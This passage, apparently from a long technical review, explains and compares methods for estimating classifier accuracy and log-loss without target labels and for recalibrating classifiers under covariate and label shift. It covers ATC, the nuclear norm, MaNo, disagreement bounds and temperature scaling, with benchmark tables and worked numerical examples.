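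With two classes, the entropy and confidence versions of ATC give the same estimate, because higher confidence always means lower entropy. They differ when there are more classes. A prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Splitting the 0.4 equally among eight other classes leaves confidence at 0.6 but raises entropy to 2.17 bits, so only the entropy version treats the second prediction as less reliable.

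ATC also needs confidence to vary between inputs. If a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99, all inputs fall on the same side of any threshold, so ATC can only estimate accuracy as 0% or 100%.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model of shift. The classifier uses one reliable feature and one misleading cue that usually agrees with the label on the source. All its errors occur where the cue points to the wrong class. If the cue becomes less reliable, such cases become more common, and errors and low-confidence predictions increase in proportion. But if the values of the reliable feature move into a narrower range on the target, ATC can overestimate accuracy. Garg and colleagues also show that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both covariate shift and label shift without information about which has occurred, because the two can produce the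 same inputs with different error rates.

### Correcting confidence for covariate shift

If the evaluator assumes covariate shift, importance weights can correct the confidences. Suppose that predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 95% of the time on easy inputs and 75% of the time on hard ones, and the source has equally many of each. If 90% of such predictions on the target are for hard inputs, their accuracy on the target is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 75% = 77%. Replacing 0.9 with 0.77, and correcting the other confidences in the same way, makes average confidence a valid estimate of target accuracy.

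NannyML, a model-monitoring software company, offers an estimator for covariate shift based on this principle. It recalibrates the classifier on weighted source cases and computes the expected performance from the corrected probabilities. The company has a commercial interest in label-free monitoring, so independent tests deserve more weight than its own. The estimator also has the weaknesses of importance weighting, especially for target inputs with few similar source cases.

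*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and studies what happens when changes in the population coincide with faults in the data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method that lets the labels and a few input features shift together. A hospital with a new patient mix and a different disease rate would need such a method, but would still have to assume that the rest of the relation between inputs and labels is stable.

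### Adding the spread over classes

A collapsed classifier can be very confident, so some scores also reward predictions that are spread over the classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, recommend the nuclear norm, which they first proposed for this purpose in 2023. They put the predictions in a matrix P with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of K classes. The nuclear norm ‖P‖∗ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in different directions. Dividing by its largest possible value gives

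score = ‖P‖∗ / √(min(n, K) × n)

With ten classes and many inputs, a classifier scores 1 if it is certain of every prediction and predicts all classes equally often. It scores 0.32 if it is certain but always predicts the same class, and 0.10 if it assigns equal probability to every class on every input. The score therefore falls when predictions become less certain or less varied.

The normalized nuclear norm also falls when the target classes are unbalanced. If one class makes up 91% of the target and the other nine make up 1% each, a classifier that is certain and always right scores only 0.59. The score also cannot detect mixed-up class names, because reordering the columns of the prediction matrix does not change its singular values.

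Confidence optimal transport (COT) also combines certainty and spread. It measures how far the predictions would have to move to become fully certain and match a given set of class frequencies. Batch mutual information, used above to check for collapse, combines the two as well.

### Changing how scores become probabilities

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) changes the probabilities instead. A network produces a raw score for each class. Softmax, the usual way to convert these scores to probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This can magnify errors in the scores. With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.67. If an error raises the first score from 2 to 4, that probability becomes 0.94.

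When a network is uncertain on the target, MaNo replaces the exponential with 1 + q + q²/2. The same error then raises the probability from 0.59 to 0.79. When the network is certain, MaNo keeps softmax. It then combines the resulting probabilities Q into one number:

score = ((1/nK) Σᵢ Σₖ Qᵢₖ⁴)^(1/4)

Xie and colleagues prove that the MaNo score decreases as the average Tsallis entropy rises. Tsallis entropy is a relative of Shannon entropy that uses powers of the probabilities instead of logarithms. MaNo therefore still measures certainty, and it gives a working classifier and a collapsed one the same score if their predictions contain the same logits in a different order.

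Anyone implementing MaNo should check the rule for choosing between the two conversions. Xie and colleagues use softmax if the average of −ln p over all inputs and classes exceeds 5. With K classes, that average is at least ln K, so the printed rule would always select softmax when there are 149 or more classes. Deng and colleagues describe the criterion as a divergence from the uniform prediction, which subtracts ln K and avoids the problem.

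### Benchmarks of accuracy estimates

Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores on images with synthetic and natural shifts, using three to five networks per collection. For each network, they fitted a straight line relating each score to the true accuracy across many test sets. The table gives the average R², which is 1 if all the points lie on the line. CUB-200 contains 200 species of birds. ImageNet-C applies effects such as noise and blur to the whole image, while ImageNet-3D's effects depend on the depth of the scene.

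| Score | CIFAR-10 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.888 | 0.769 | 0.831 | 0.916 |
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| DoC | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.874 | 0.953 |
| ATC (confidence version) | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 |
| Batch mutual information | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.958 |
| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
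| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 |

Entropy does well on ImageNet-3D and reasonably well on CIFAR-10, but it is worse than average confidence in every column, though sometimes only slightly. The averages also hide large differences between networks. On ImageNet-C, entropy had an R² of 0.958 for a vision transformer but only 0.355 for ConvNeXt, where the nuclear norm reached 0.967. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt's confidence responds unusually to corruption, which may explain entropy's low R² there.

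A score can have a high R² and still estimate accuracy poorly. For example, a score that is always 20 points too high has an R² of 1. To turn the nuclear norm into an accuracy estimate, an evaluator must fit a line on labelled shifted datasets and assume that the target lies on the same line. Deng and colleagues found that real shifts, such as sketches of ImageNet classes, fell close to a line fitted on synthetic corruptions, which gives some support to this assumption for similar images.

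The nuclear norm and the other combined scores became less reliable when Deng and colleagues made the classes very unbalanced. They worked as long as the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC stayed reliable at every level of imbalance tested. For readmission at Amsterdam UMC, the ratio is about 0.06, so a combined score would be a bad choice.

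The results for MaNo depend heavily on the test. Xie and colleagues report an average R² of 0.993 for it on ImageNet-C, while Deng and colleagues found 0.814 with other networks. Each group's own score did best in its own comparison, although Weijian Deng worked on both papers. In Xie and colleagues' tests, entropy did much worse on natural shifts than on synthetic ones. Its average R² was 0.969 on ImageNet-C but 0.438 on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where MaNo reached 0.891. Part of MaNo's advantage comes from the changed conversion. With one network on PACS, this change raised MaNo's R² from 0.541 to 0.827 and the nuclear norm's from 0.609 to 0.851, but slightly lowered that of average confidence.

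*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests estimators on radar detectors rather than ordinary image collections. It compares average confidence with POT, a method that uses the training data's class frequencies as its reference. POT was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted class frequencies, and most of its errors were below 10 percentage points. Because its reference does not adapt to the predictions, POT could give misleading estimates if the true class frequencies changed a lot.

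Garg and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the true accuracy. The table gives the average absolute difference in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. In the disagreement column, the estimated error rate is the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks predict different classes.

| Target | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
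|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Living-17, same subgroups | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
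| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

Both versions of ATC estimate accuracy with much less error than average confidence does, and neither is consistently better than the other. The entropy version does best on natural ImageNet shifts but has almost twice the error of the confidence version on synthetic ones. Without temperature scaling, the error of average confidence on natural ImageNet shifts rises from 6.02 to 18.13 points.

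In the older comparison by Guillory and colleagues, the difference in confidence (DoC) predicted accuracy better than the difference in entropy. They fitted lines on synthetic corruptions of ImageNet for 12 networks and tested the lines on six natural shifts. Assuming unchanged accuracy gave an average error of 23 points. Average confidence reduced the error to 9.2, the entropy difference to 7.5 and DoC to 5.0. They attribute DoC's advantage to confidence using only the probability of the top class. Even without the fitted line, DoC had an error of 7.2 points.

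### Shifts on which every method fails

The last two rows of the table show targets with new subgroups. The classes are broad categories, and the target contains kinds of animals or objects that the source lacks. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. All the methods have errors above 10 points on these targets, with the entropy version of ATC doing best. Labels from other shifts help only partly. On the new subgroups of Living-17, fitting a line on the familiar subgroups reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, which is still higher than ATC's 10.22 without fitting.

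ImageNet-A is even harder. It consists of unaltered photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong, and accuracy on them was 87 points lower on average than on ordinary images. Guillory and colleagues report an error in estimated accuracy of 47.6 points for average confidence and 38.9 for DoC with a line fitted on synthetic shifts. Fitting on natural shifts lowered DoC's error to 29.3 and the entropy difference's to 37.1, but both are still far too large for practical use.

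All of these methods also fail under concept shift that leaves the inputs, and so the predictions, unchanged. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) states explicitly that additional constraints are needed. It also uses entropy more modestly, to work out how much the shift in each feature has contributed to the change in certainty. A hospital could use this to learn that a new laboratory test has made its model less certain, even if it could not tell how many predictions are now wrong.

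A few labels can reduce the dependence on assumptions. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) tracks a gradual shift by matching each batch of unlabelled inputs to the previous one, starting from the labelled source. It also measures how uncertain its estimate has become and selects inputs to label. The method suits a slowly changing patient population better than a move to another hospital. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that, even without shift, unlabelled data cannot replace all labels in its setting, because the number of labels needed grows with the range of possible labelling rules.

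### An upper bound from disagreement

The methods so far give a single estimate with no indication of how wrong it might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for the worst plausible error rate instead. They train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the original one on the source data and disagree with it on the target data. If a simple critic can do both, the true labels might also match the original classifier's predictions on the source and differ from them on the target.

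Let ε be the share of inputs on which two labellings differ. For the classifier h and the true labels y,

ε_T(h, y) = ε_S(h, y) + [ε_T(h, y) − ε_S(h, y)]

where S is the source and T the target. The term in brackets is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labels in it with the critic c, which gives ε_T(h, c) − ε_S(h, c), the disagreement discrepancy. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, the result is an upper bound on the target error.

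Suppose the classifier has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of source inputs and 34% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 30 points and the bound is 40%. A finite sample adds a margin of

√((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

for n_S source cases, n_T target inputs and a failure probability δ. With 1,000 of each and δ = 0.01, the margin is 10.7 points, so the bound on the error rate is 50.7%. With 10,000 of each, the margin is 3.4 points.

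The derivation assumes that one rule produces the labels on both source and target. It also assumes that the critic found in training has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics because earlier research suggests that a linear function of a network's features can often classify shifted data well. If so, the true labels are not much more complicated than the critics, and some critic should have a discrepancy at least as large as theirs. If the labels change but the input distribution does not, no critic has a discrepancy above zero, and the bound stays near the source error however wrong the classifier has become.

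Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including satellite and medical ones. The table covers networks whose training did not force source and target features to look alike. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last column gives the average overestimate, in percentage points, among cases where a method overestimated accuracy.

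| Method | Average absolute error | Coverage | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC, entropy version | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Disagreement bound, critic uses raw scores | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| Disagreement bound, critic uses all features | 28.1 | 100% | 0 |

ATC and COT were closest to the true accuracy on average but overestimated it in at least 70% of cases. The earlier methods also overestimated by more as true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable when an evaluator most needs a warning. The disagreement bound underestimated accuracy by 15 or 28 points on average but almost never overestimated it.

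Some training methods make source and target features hard to tell apart, which also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently on the two. For networks trained this way, coverage of the version with raw scores fell to 75%. The version with all features still covered every case, but its average error was 19 points. A hospital that requires at least 80% accuracy could approve a model if the bound is 80% or higher, but a bound below 80% would not prove that the model is less accurate than that.

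### Ranking models and checkpoints

Choosing between models is a different task from estimating their accuracy. Estimates that are 15 points too high for every model still rank the models correctly, but three-point errors in opposite directions can reverse the order of two models whose accuracies differ by two points. Models also differ in how overconfident they are, which matters more when comparing models than when comparing one model's performance on several targets.

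Deng and colleagues ranked 180 networks trained on ImageNet and 90 vision-language models on shifted versions of ImageNet, and 65 networks on shifted versions of CIFAR-10. They also used three other tasks, which they call WILDS: tumour images from a hospital outside the training data, wildlife photographs, and images in different styles. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with true accuracy or, for the wildlife photographs, with a score that weights each class equally. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

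| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.523 |
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 |
| ATC (confidence version) | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 |
| Batch mutual information | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 |

Entropy was the worst of these scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and its correlation with accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images was only 0.023. ATC did much better on ImageNet, probably because it sets a separate threshold for each model and so corrects for differences in overconfidence. However, ATC sets these thresholds on source data, and its correlation on the tumour images was 0.111, compared with 0.772 for the nuclear norm. Batch mutual information had a negative correlation on the wildlife photographs, where some species are much more common than others.

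The comparison omits an obvious baseline, each model's accuracy on the source. ATC and DoC both use that accuracy, so some of their success may come from the same models being accurate on both source and target. Studies that rank models should include this baseline.

The case for this baseline is stronger when ranking checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved during training. It did best for most training algorithms in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2022 comparison of a million checkpoints. Entropy is an especially poor way to rank checkpoints from entropy minimisation, since it would usually rank later ones higher.

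*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a system that learns from reference models how shifts affect performance and then estimates the performance of new models on new unlabelled datasets. The system is meant for routine screening of image classifiers and models that translate questions into database queries. It depends on labelled reference data, so its estimates are most credible when the new model and dataset resemble the reference ones.

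### Whether these methods estimate log-loss

Guillory, Garg, Rosenfeld, Xie, Deng and their colleagues all estimate accuracy or error rate, not log-loss. Equally accurate classifiers can have very different log-losses, so neither an accuracy estimate nor the disagreement bound puts an upper limit on log-loss.

For log-loss, the counterpart of average confidence is average entropy, which equals log-loss if the classifier is calibrated for all classes on the target. The counterpart of DoC adds the change in average entropy to the source log-loss, which assumes that the loss-entropy gap (log-loss minus average entropy) stays the same. If the OLVG model had given every patient its average prediction for that patient's hospital, the DoC counterpart would have estimated a log-loss of 0.473 bits for Amsterdam UMC. The true value would have been 0.339 bits, because the gap was almost zero at OLVG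 and −0.13 bits at Amsterdam UMC.

Importance weighting and the three-view method of Steinhardt and Liang estimate log-loss directly. Recalibration on weighted source cases can too. If it gives corrected probabilities cₖ for an input to which the classifier gave pₖ, the expected loss on that input is −Σₖ cₖ log₂ pₖ, and averaging this over the target inputs gives the log-loss. The corrected probabilities must be right for every class, not just the predicted one, and small errors matter most for classes to which the classifier gave a probability close to zero.

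## Recalibrating a classifier for the target

Recalibration removes calibration loss from a classifier's probabilities. This is simple with labels from the target distribution, but without them every method relies on an assumption about the shift, and a wrong assumption can make the probabilities worse.

### Temperature scaling

A neural network computes a raw score f(x, k) for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all scores by one positive number T, the temperature:

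p(k | x) = exp(f(x, k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(f(x, j)/T)

Dividing the scores by a positive number T does not change which score is highest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. Entropy rises with T unless all the scores are equal. Log-loss falls until T reaches its best value, then rises.

With two classes, T divides the log odds. For the classifier that gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and is right 80% of the time, the log odds should fall from 4.60 to 1.39, the log odds of 0.8. The best temperature is therefore 4.60/1.39, or about 3.3.

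| Temperature | Probability of predicted class | Entropy (bits) | Log-loss (bits) | Bits gained over uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 1.340 | −0.340 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.441 | 0.801 | 0.199 |
| 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.963 | 0.839 | 0.161 |

Scaling to the best temperature makes the classifier much less certain but more informative. The equally accurate classifier that assigns probability 0.6 to its predicted class needs a temperature of 0.29, which lowers its entropy to the same 0.722 bits.

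To find T, one minimises log-loss on labelled cases. Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, show that at the best temperature

Σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σᵢ Σₖ p(k | xᵢ) f(xᵢ, k)

The true classes then have the same total score as the predictions imply. Correct predictions pull T down and wrong ones push it up.

This equation also makes average log-loss equal to average entropy. In nats, the loss on one case is ln Z(x) − f(x, y)/T, where Z(x) is the denominator in the formula for p, and the entropy is ln Z(x) − Σₖ p(k | x) f(x, k)/T. The equation makes the second terms equal on average. Fitting a temperature therefore always closes the loss-entropy gap on the cases used to fit it, even if the classifier remains miscalibrated. For example, the gap is already zero for the earlier classifier that always gives its predicted class a probability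 of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time for one predicted class and always for the other. Its best temperature is therefore 1, and its calibration loss of 0.108 bits remains.

### Separating calibration loss from refinement loss

An evaluator with labelled target data can split it at random, fit the recalibration on one part, and measure log-loss on the other before and after recalibrating. The drop in log-loss estimates how much calibration loss the chosen method can remove. The remaining log-loss is an upper estimate of the refinement loss, since the method may be too simple or too poorly fitted to remove all the calibration loss.

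In the earlier sample of 1,000 cases, the classifier always gave its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and had a log-loss of 0.598 bits, worse than the 0.469 bits of a constant forecast of the class frequencies. A temperature of about 2 lowers its confidence to 0.912, equal to its accuracy, and its log-loss to 0.430 bits, which is better than the constant forecast. But its class A predictions are right 93.6% of the time and its class B predictions only 58.8%, and no single temperature can match both rates. Platt scaling can match both because it multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. It reduces the log-loss to the refinement loss of 0.388 bits, so temperature scaling had removed 0.168 of the 0.210 bits of calibration loss.

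More flexible methods need more labels. With n labels, each fitted parameter adds roughly 1/(2n ln 2) bits to the expected log-loss on new cases, or about 0.007 bits when n is 100. Temperature scaling is therefore a sensible choice for a small target sample. If a more flexible method doesn't lower the log-loss further on a large sample, most of the remaining loss is probably refinement loss.

Being able to recalibrate later also affects when to stop training. People usually keep the version of a network with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues instead propose choosing the version with the lowest refinement loss on validation data and calibrating it afterwards. The two losses can reach their minimum at different times. Once a network separates the training classes well, further training pushes it towards extreme confidence that is justified on the training data but not on new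 data.

Suppose one version of a classifier has a calibration loss of 0.05 bits and a refinement loss of 0.55 bits, and a later version has 0.25 and 0.45. The usual rule picks the first because its total log-loss is lower, at 0.60 bits against 0.70. After perfect recalibration, the second is better, at 0.45 bits against 0.55. Choosing the second is risky on a shifted target, though. Its extra calibration loss remains if nobody can recalibrate it there, and its refinement advantage on the source may not carry over.

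### Covariate shift

A temperature fitted on source data works on the target if inputs with the same prediction have the same label frequencies in both distributions. Covariate shift can break this condition because inputs with the same prediction may include both easy and hard ones, in proportions that differ between source and target.

Suppose a binary classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and is right on 95% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones. If the source has equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 82.5%, and the best temperature for the source, 2.96, lowers its confidence to 0.825. If 90% of target inputs are hard, its accuracy falls to 72.5%. At the source temperature, its log-loss on the target is 0.893 bits, which is above its predictive entropy of 0.669 bits, so it is still overconfident. But the source temperature helps a lot, since the log-loss without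 recalibration would be 1.84 bits. The best temperature for the target, 4.74, would reduce the log-loss only slightly more, to 0.849 bits.

Importance weighting can find that temperature. If the evaluator weights the source losses by 0.2 for easy inputs and 1.8 for hard ones before fitting, the fitted temperature is 4.74. This method needs the same assumptions and checks as a weighted estimate of log-loss. It is also a warning sign if the temperature changes a lot when the evaluator refits it on bootstrap samples, because this means that a few heavily weighted cases determine it. A temperature fitted on 100 target labels would lose only about 0.007 bits on average, compared with 0.044 for the source temperature.

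Some methods apply the weights to calibration error instead of log-loss. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes two of them, CPCS and TransCal. CPCS minimises an upper bound on expected calibration error (ECE), using weights from a classifier that distinguishes source from target inputs. TransCal grew out of the observation that adapting a network to a new target often raised its accuracy but worsened its calibration. It estimates weighted calibration error with less bias and variance than CPCS.

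Mozafari and colleagues' method needs no source data, so it would suit a hospital that has only a vendor's finished model. It uses unlabelled target inputs and the class frequencies, which it assumes are known and unchanged. It first scales the scores so that the estimated class membership of the inputs fits those frequencies. Then it fits a temperature by minimising log-loss over all possible labels of each input, weighted by how plausible each label is.

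However, class frequencies are little help in detecting overconfidence. Suppose a binary classifier always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and predicts two balanced classes equally often. Its unlabelled predictions and the class frequencies can be identical whether it is right 80% or 60% of the time, so the method would choose the same temperature in both cases. The method also assumes that only the scale of the scores is wrong. If hospital records show that the outcome has become more or less common, its assumption about class frequencies is wrong.

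### Expectation consistency

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a condition under which a classifier calibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target after a covariate shift. The condition holds if, for each prediction, the inputs that receive it have the same average true label probabilities on source and target. The label frequencies for each prediction are then also the same, even if the inputs themselves have very different distributions.

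In their example, the source inputs are normally distributed around −0.5 and the target inputs around 0.5. The classifier gives class 1 a probability of 1 − 0.25x², but the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Inputs of −1 and 1 both receive 0.75, but their true probability is 0.5. Although −1 is more common on the source and 1 on the target, the classifier is equally miscalibrated on both, so a correction learned on the source would also work on the target.

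The training method has four steps:

1. Train an extra output layer on source labels to estimate the true label probabilities.
2. Group source and target inputs by the classifier's prediction.
3. In each group, compare the average estimated label probabilities on source and target.
4. Average the differences, weighted by each group's share of the target, and add the result to the ordinary training loss.

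The last quantity is the expectation consistency loss (ECL). It needs no importance weights, so a few cases with large weights cannot dominate it. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of groups, as it does for ECE.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of digits, the handwritten MNIST and USPS and the photographed house numbers of SVHN. Each collection served once as the target, with the other two as the source. The table gives the average ECE over ten runs, in percentage points, for LeNet-5, one of three networks. PseudoCal calibrates on artificial data made by blending target images. The robust learning method belongs to the same family as the deep robust classifier described earlier. The last column shows calibration with target labels.

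| Target | Uncalibrated | Source temperature | TransCal | Robust learning | PseudoCal | ECL | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The source temperature hardly helped on any target. ECL did best among the methods that don't use target labels, but calibration with target labels was far better. ECL changes the network itself, so it also changed accuracy, by between −1.2 and +2.1 points across the three networks.

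Calibration on SVHN remained poor despite a large improvement. Another network, DenseNet40, had an ECE of 80.8 points before calibration and 38.4 with ECL. If the initial error was entirely overconfidence, the network was right at most 19% of the time. A very high temperature would keep that accuracy and bring every confidence close to 10%, so the ECE would be at most about 10 points. An almost uninformative forecast would then have been better calibrated than the ECL network.

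The method assumes that the probability of each label given the input is the same in the source and the target, which Dong and colleagues state as a limitation. The extra output layer must also estimate these probabilities well on the target, although it learns only from source labels. When the source is handwriting and the target is photographs, many of its estimates are extrapolations. The loss can then be close to zero while the estimates are wrong. An evaluator could train two such layers on different parts of the source and compare them on the target. Strong disagreement would be a sign that the estimates are unreliable, though agreement would be only weak evidence that they are accurate.

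### Label shift

To correct for label shift, we apply Bayes' rule as in the pneumonia example, multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its target frequency to its source frequency and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose two classes are equally common on the source but make up 90% and 10% of the target. If the classifier gives the common class 0.6 for some input, multiplying each probability by the ratio of target to source frequency gives 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the corrected probability of the common class is 1.08/1.16 = 0.931. Entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.362 bits. If the classifier instead gives the rare class 0.6, the corrected probability of that class is 0.12/0.84 = 0.143, so the predicted class changes, which temperature scaling can never make happen.

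If the classifier makes only these two predictions, equally often on the source and calibrated there, it is right 60% of the time on either class. Its accuracy on the target is therefore also 60%, and its log-loss and entropy there are both 0.971 bits. Since the gap is zero and average confidence equals accuracy, even a temperature fitted on target labels would change nothing. The label-shift correction, however, lowers log-loss to 0.458 bits and raises accuracy to 90%. Almost all of the improvement comes from knowing the class frequencies, since always predicting those frequencies gives a log-loss of 0.469 bits.

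The target frequencies are usually unknown, but if label shift holds, they can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Suppose that on the source, the classifier predicts the common class for 60% of that class's members and 40% of the other class's. If it predicts the common class for 58% of target inputs, the estimated frequency of that class is (0.58 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 90%. This method is called the adjusted count, and Lipton and colleagues introduced it to machine learning under another name. The estimate is imprecise when the classifier is weak. In this example, its standard error is 7.8 percentage points with 1,000 target inputs.

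A 2002 method, which Moreo calls EMQ, starts with the source frequencies and corrects every prediction with them. It then averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats both steps until the frequencies stop changing. In the example, the estimate is 51.6% after one round and slowly approaches 90%. The method requires a classifier calibrated on the source.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, weight labelled source cases by the ratios of class frequencies before recalibrating. They tested the same weights on prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one with a fixed probability. On wine-quality data, they changed the shares of three grades from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Without weights, the sets contained the true grade too rarely. Estimated weights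 corrected most of the shortfall and did only slightly worse than the true weights.

An evaluator can detect some failures of the label shift assumption without target labels. In the example, the share of inputs predicted as the common class must lie between 40% and 60% under label shift. If it were 65%, the adjusted count would give an impossible frequency of 125%. With more detailed predictions, the evaluator can check whether any mixture of the two source classes reproduces the distribution of predictions on the target. If none does, the distribution of inputs within the classes must have changed.

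An independent figure for the class frequency provides another test, because the corrected probabilities should average to it. At Amsterdam UMC, the outcome rate was 5.9%, compared with 6.9% at OLVG. Correcting a predicted risk of 10.0%, the OLVG model's average at Amsterdam UMC, for this difference gives only 8.6%. Label shift therefore explains little of the overestimate. (Frequencies from EMQ cannot serve for this test, since the method makes the averages agree by construction.)

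### Using an estimate of target accuracy

Another approach is to estimate accuracy on the target and choose the temperature at which average confidence matches that estimate. In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) calibrates networks using an accuracy estimate based on source performance and the difference between source and target. Penso found that earlier methods for unlabelled targets often fail when this difference is large.

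In the example with easy and hard inputs, an accuracy estimate of 72.5% leads to the right temperature. An estimate of 82.5% would increase log-loss by only 0.044 bits, but an estimate of 95% would raise it to 1.24 bits, which is worse than the uniform baseline. Overestimates are therefore the main danger, and several of the estimators in the previous section usually overestimated accuracy. If different estimators disagree strongly, the evaluator has no good basis for choosing a temperature.

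A correct accuracy estimate may not be enough either. In the label-shift example, confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the method would change nothing, even though an improvement of 0.51 bits is available.

No label-free method can detect the label swap described earlier, which raised the log-loss of the calibrated 80%-accurate classifier to 1.922 bits. Even with target labels, temperature scaling can only reduce the log-loss towards 1 bit, by moving the predictions towards 0.5. Platt scaling can multiply the log odds by −1, which reverses the predictions and brings the log-loss back to 0.722 bits.

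### How calibration, class frequencies and accuracy are connected

Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for calibration, estimating class frequencies or estimating accuracy could also be used to solve the other two tasks. If the predicted probabilities of a class are calibrated, their average is the frequency of that class. Accuracy can be found by calibrating separately on the inputs predicted as positive and those predicted as negative, then averaging the probability that each prediction is right. Conversely, applying a perfect estimator of class frequencies to all inputs that share a score gives the calibrated probability for that score.

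The accuracy within each predicted class also determines the class frequencies. In the label-shift example, 58% of inputs are predicted as the common class, and 93.1% of those predictions are correct. The other 42% are predicted as the rare class, but 85.7% of them belong to the common class. The common class therefore makes up 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.857 = 90% of the target.

The proofs rely on methods that work on any group of inputs, including groups selected by the classifier's own scores. Real methods rarely do, so Moreo tested how well methods built for one task perform on the others. For covariate shift, Moreo trained three language models on reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes or Yelp and tested them on samples of 250 reviews with a growing share from another site, using 100 samples for each of the 18 combinations of model, training site and other site. For label shift, Moreo used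 ten tabular datasets and four kinds of classifier, again with 100 samples of 250 cases each, with the share of positives varying from 0 to 100%.

Under covariate shift, none of the four dedicated calibration methods beat ordinary Platt scaling fitted on source data overall. Three of them beat it only when the source was Yelp business reviews and the target was film reviews. Adapted versions of DoC and of two class-frequency estimators gave the lowest calibration errors. All three review collections had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which probably favoured methods that don't adjust class frequencies.

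Under label shift, the methods designed for it did clearly better. The table gives their average rank among 16 methods and the calibration error in two cases. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and observed frequencies, times 100, so a value of 1 means a typical difference of 10 percentage points. LasCal fits a temperature under the label-shift assumption. DMCal, one of Moreo's new methods, finds the mixture of source classes that best matches the target predictions and computes the calibrated probabilities from that mixture.

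| Method | Average rank | Logistic regression, Pageblocks data | Naive Bayes, Yeast data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling on source | 9.75 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| LasCal | 7.11 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| EMQ | 5.71 | 1.0 | 35.1 |
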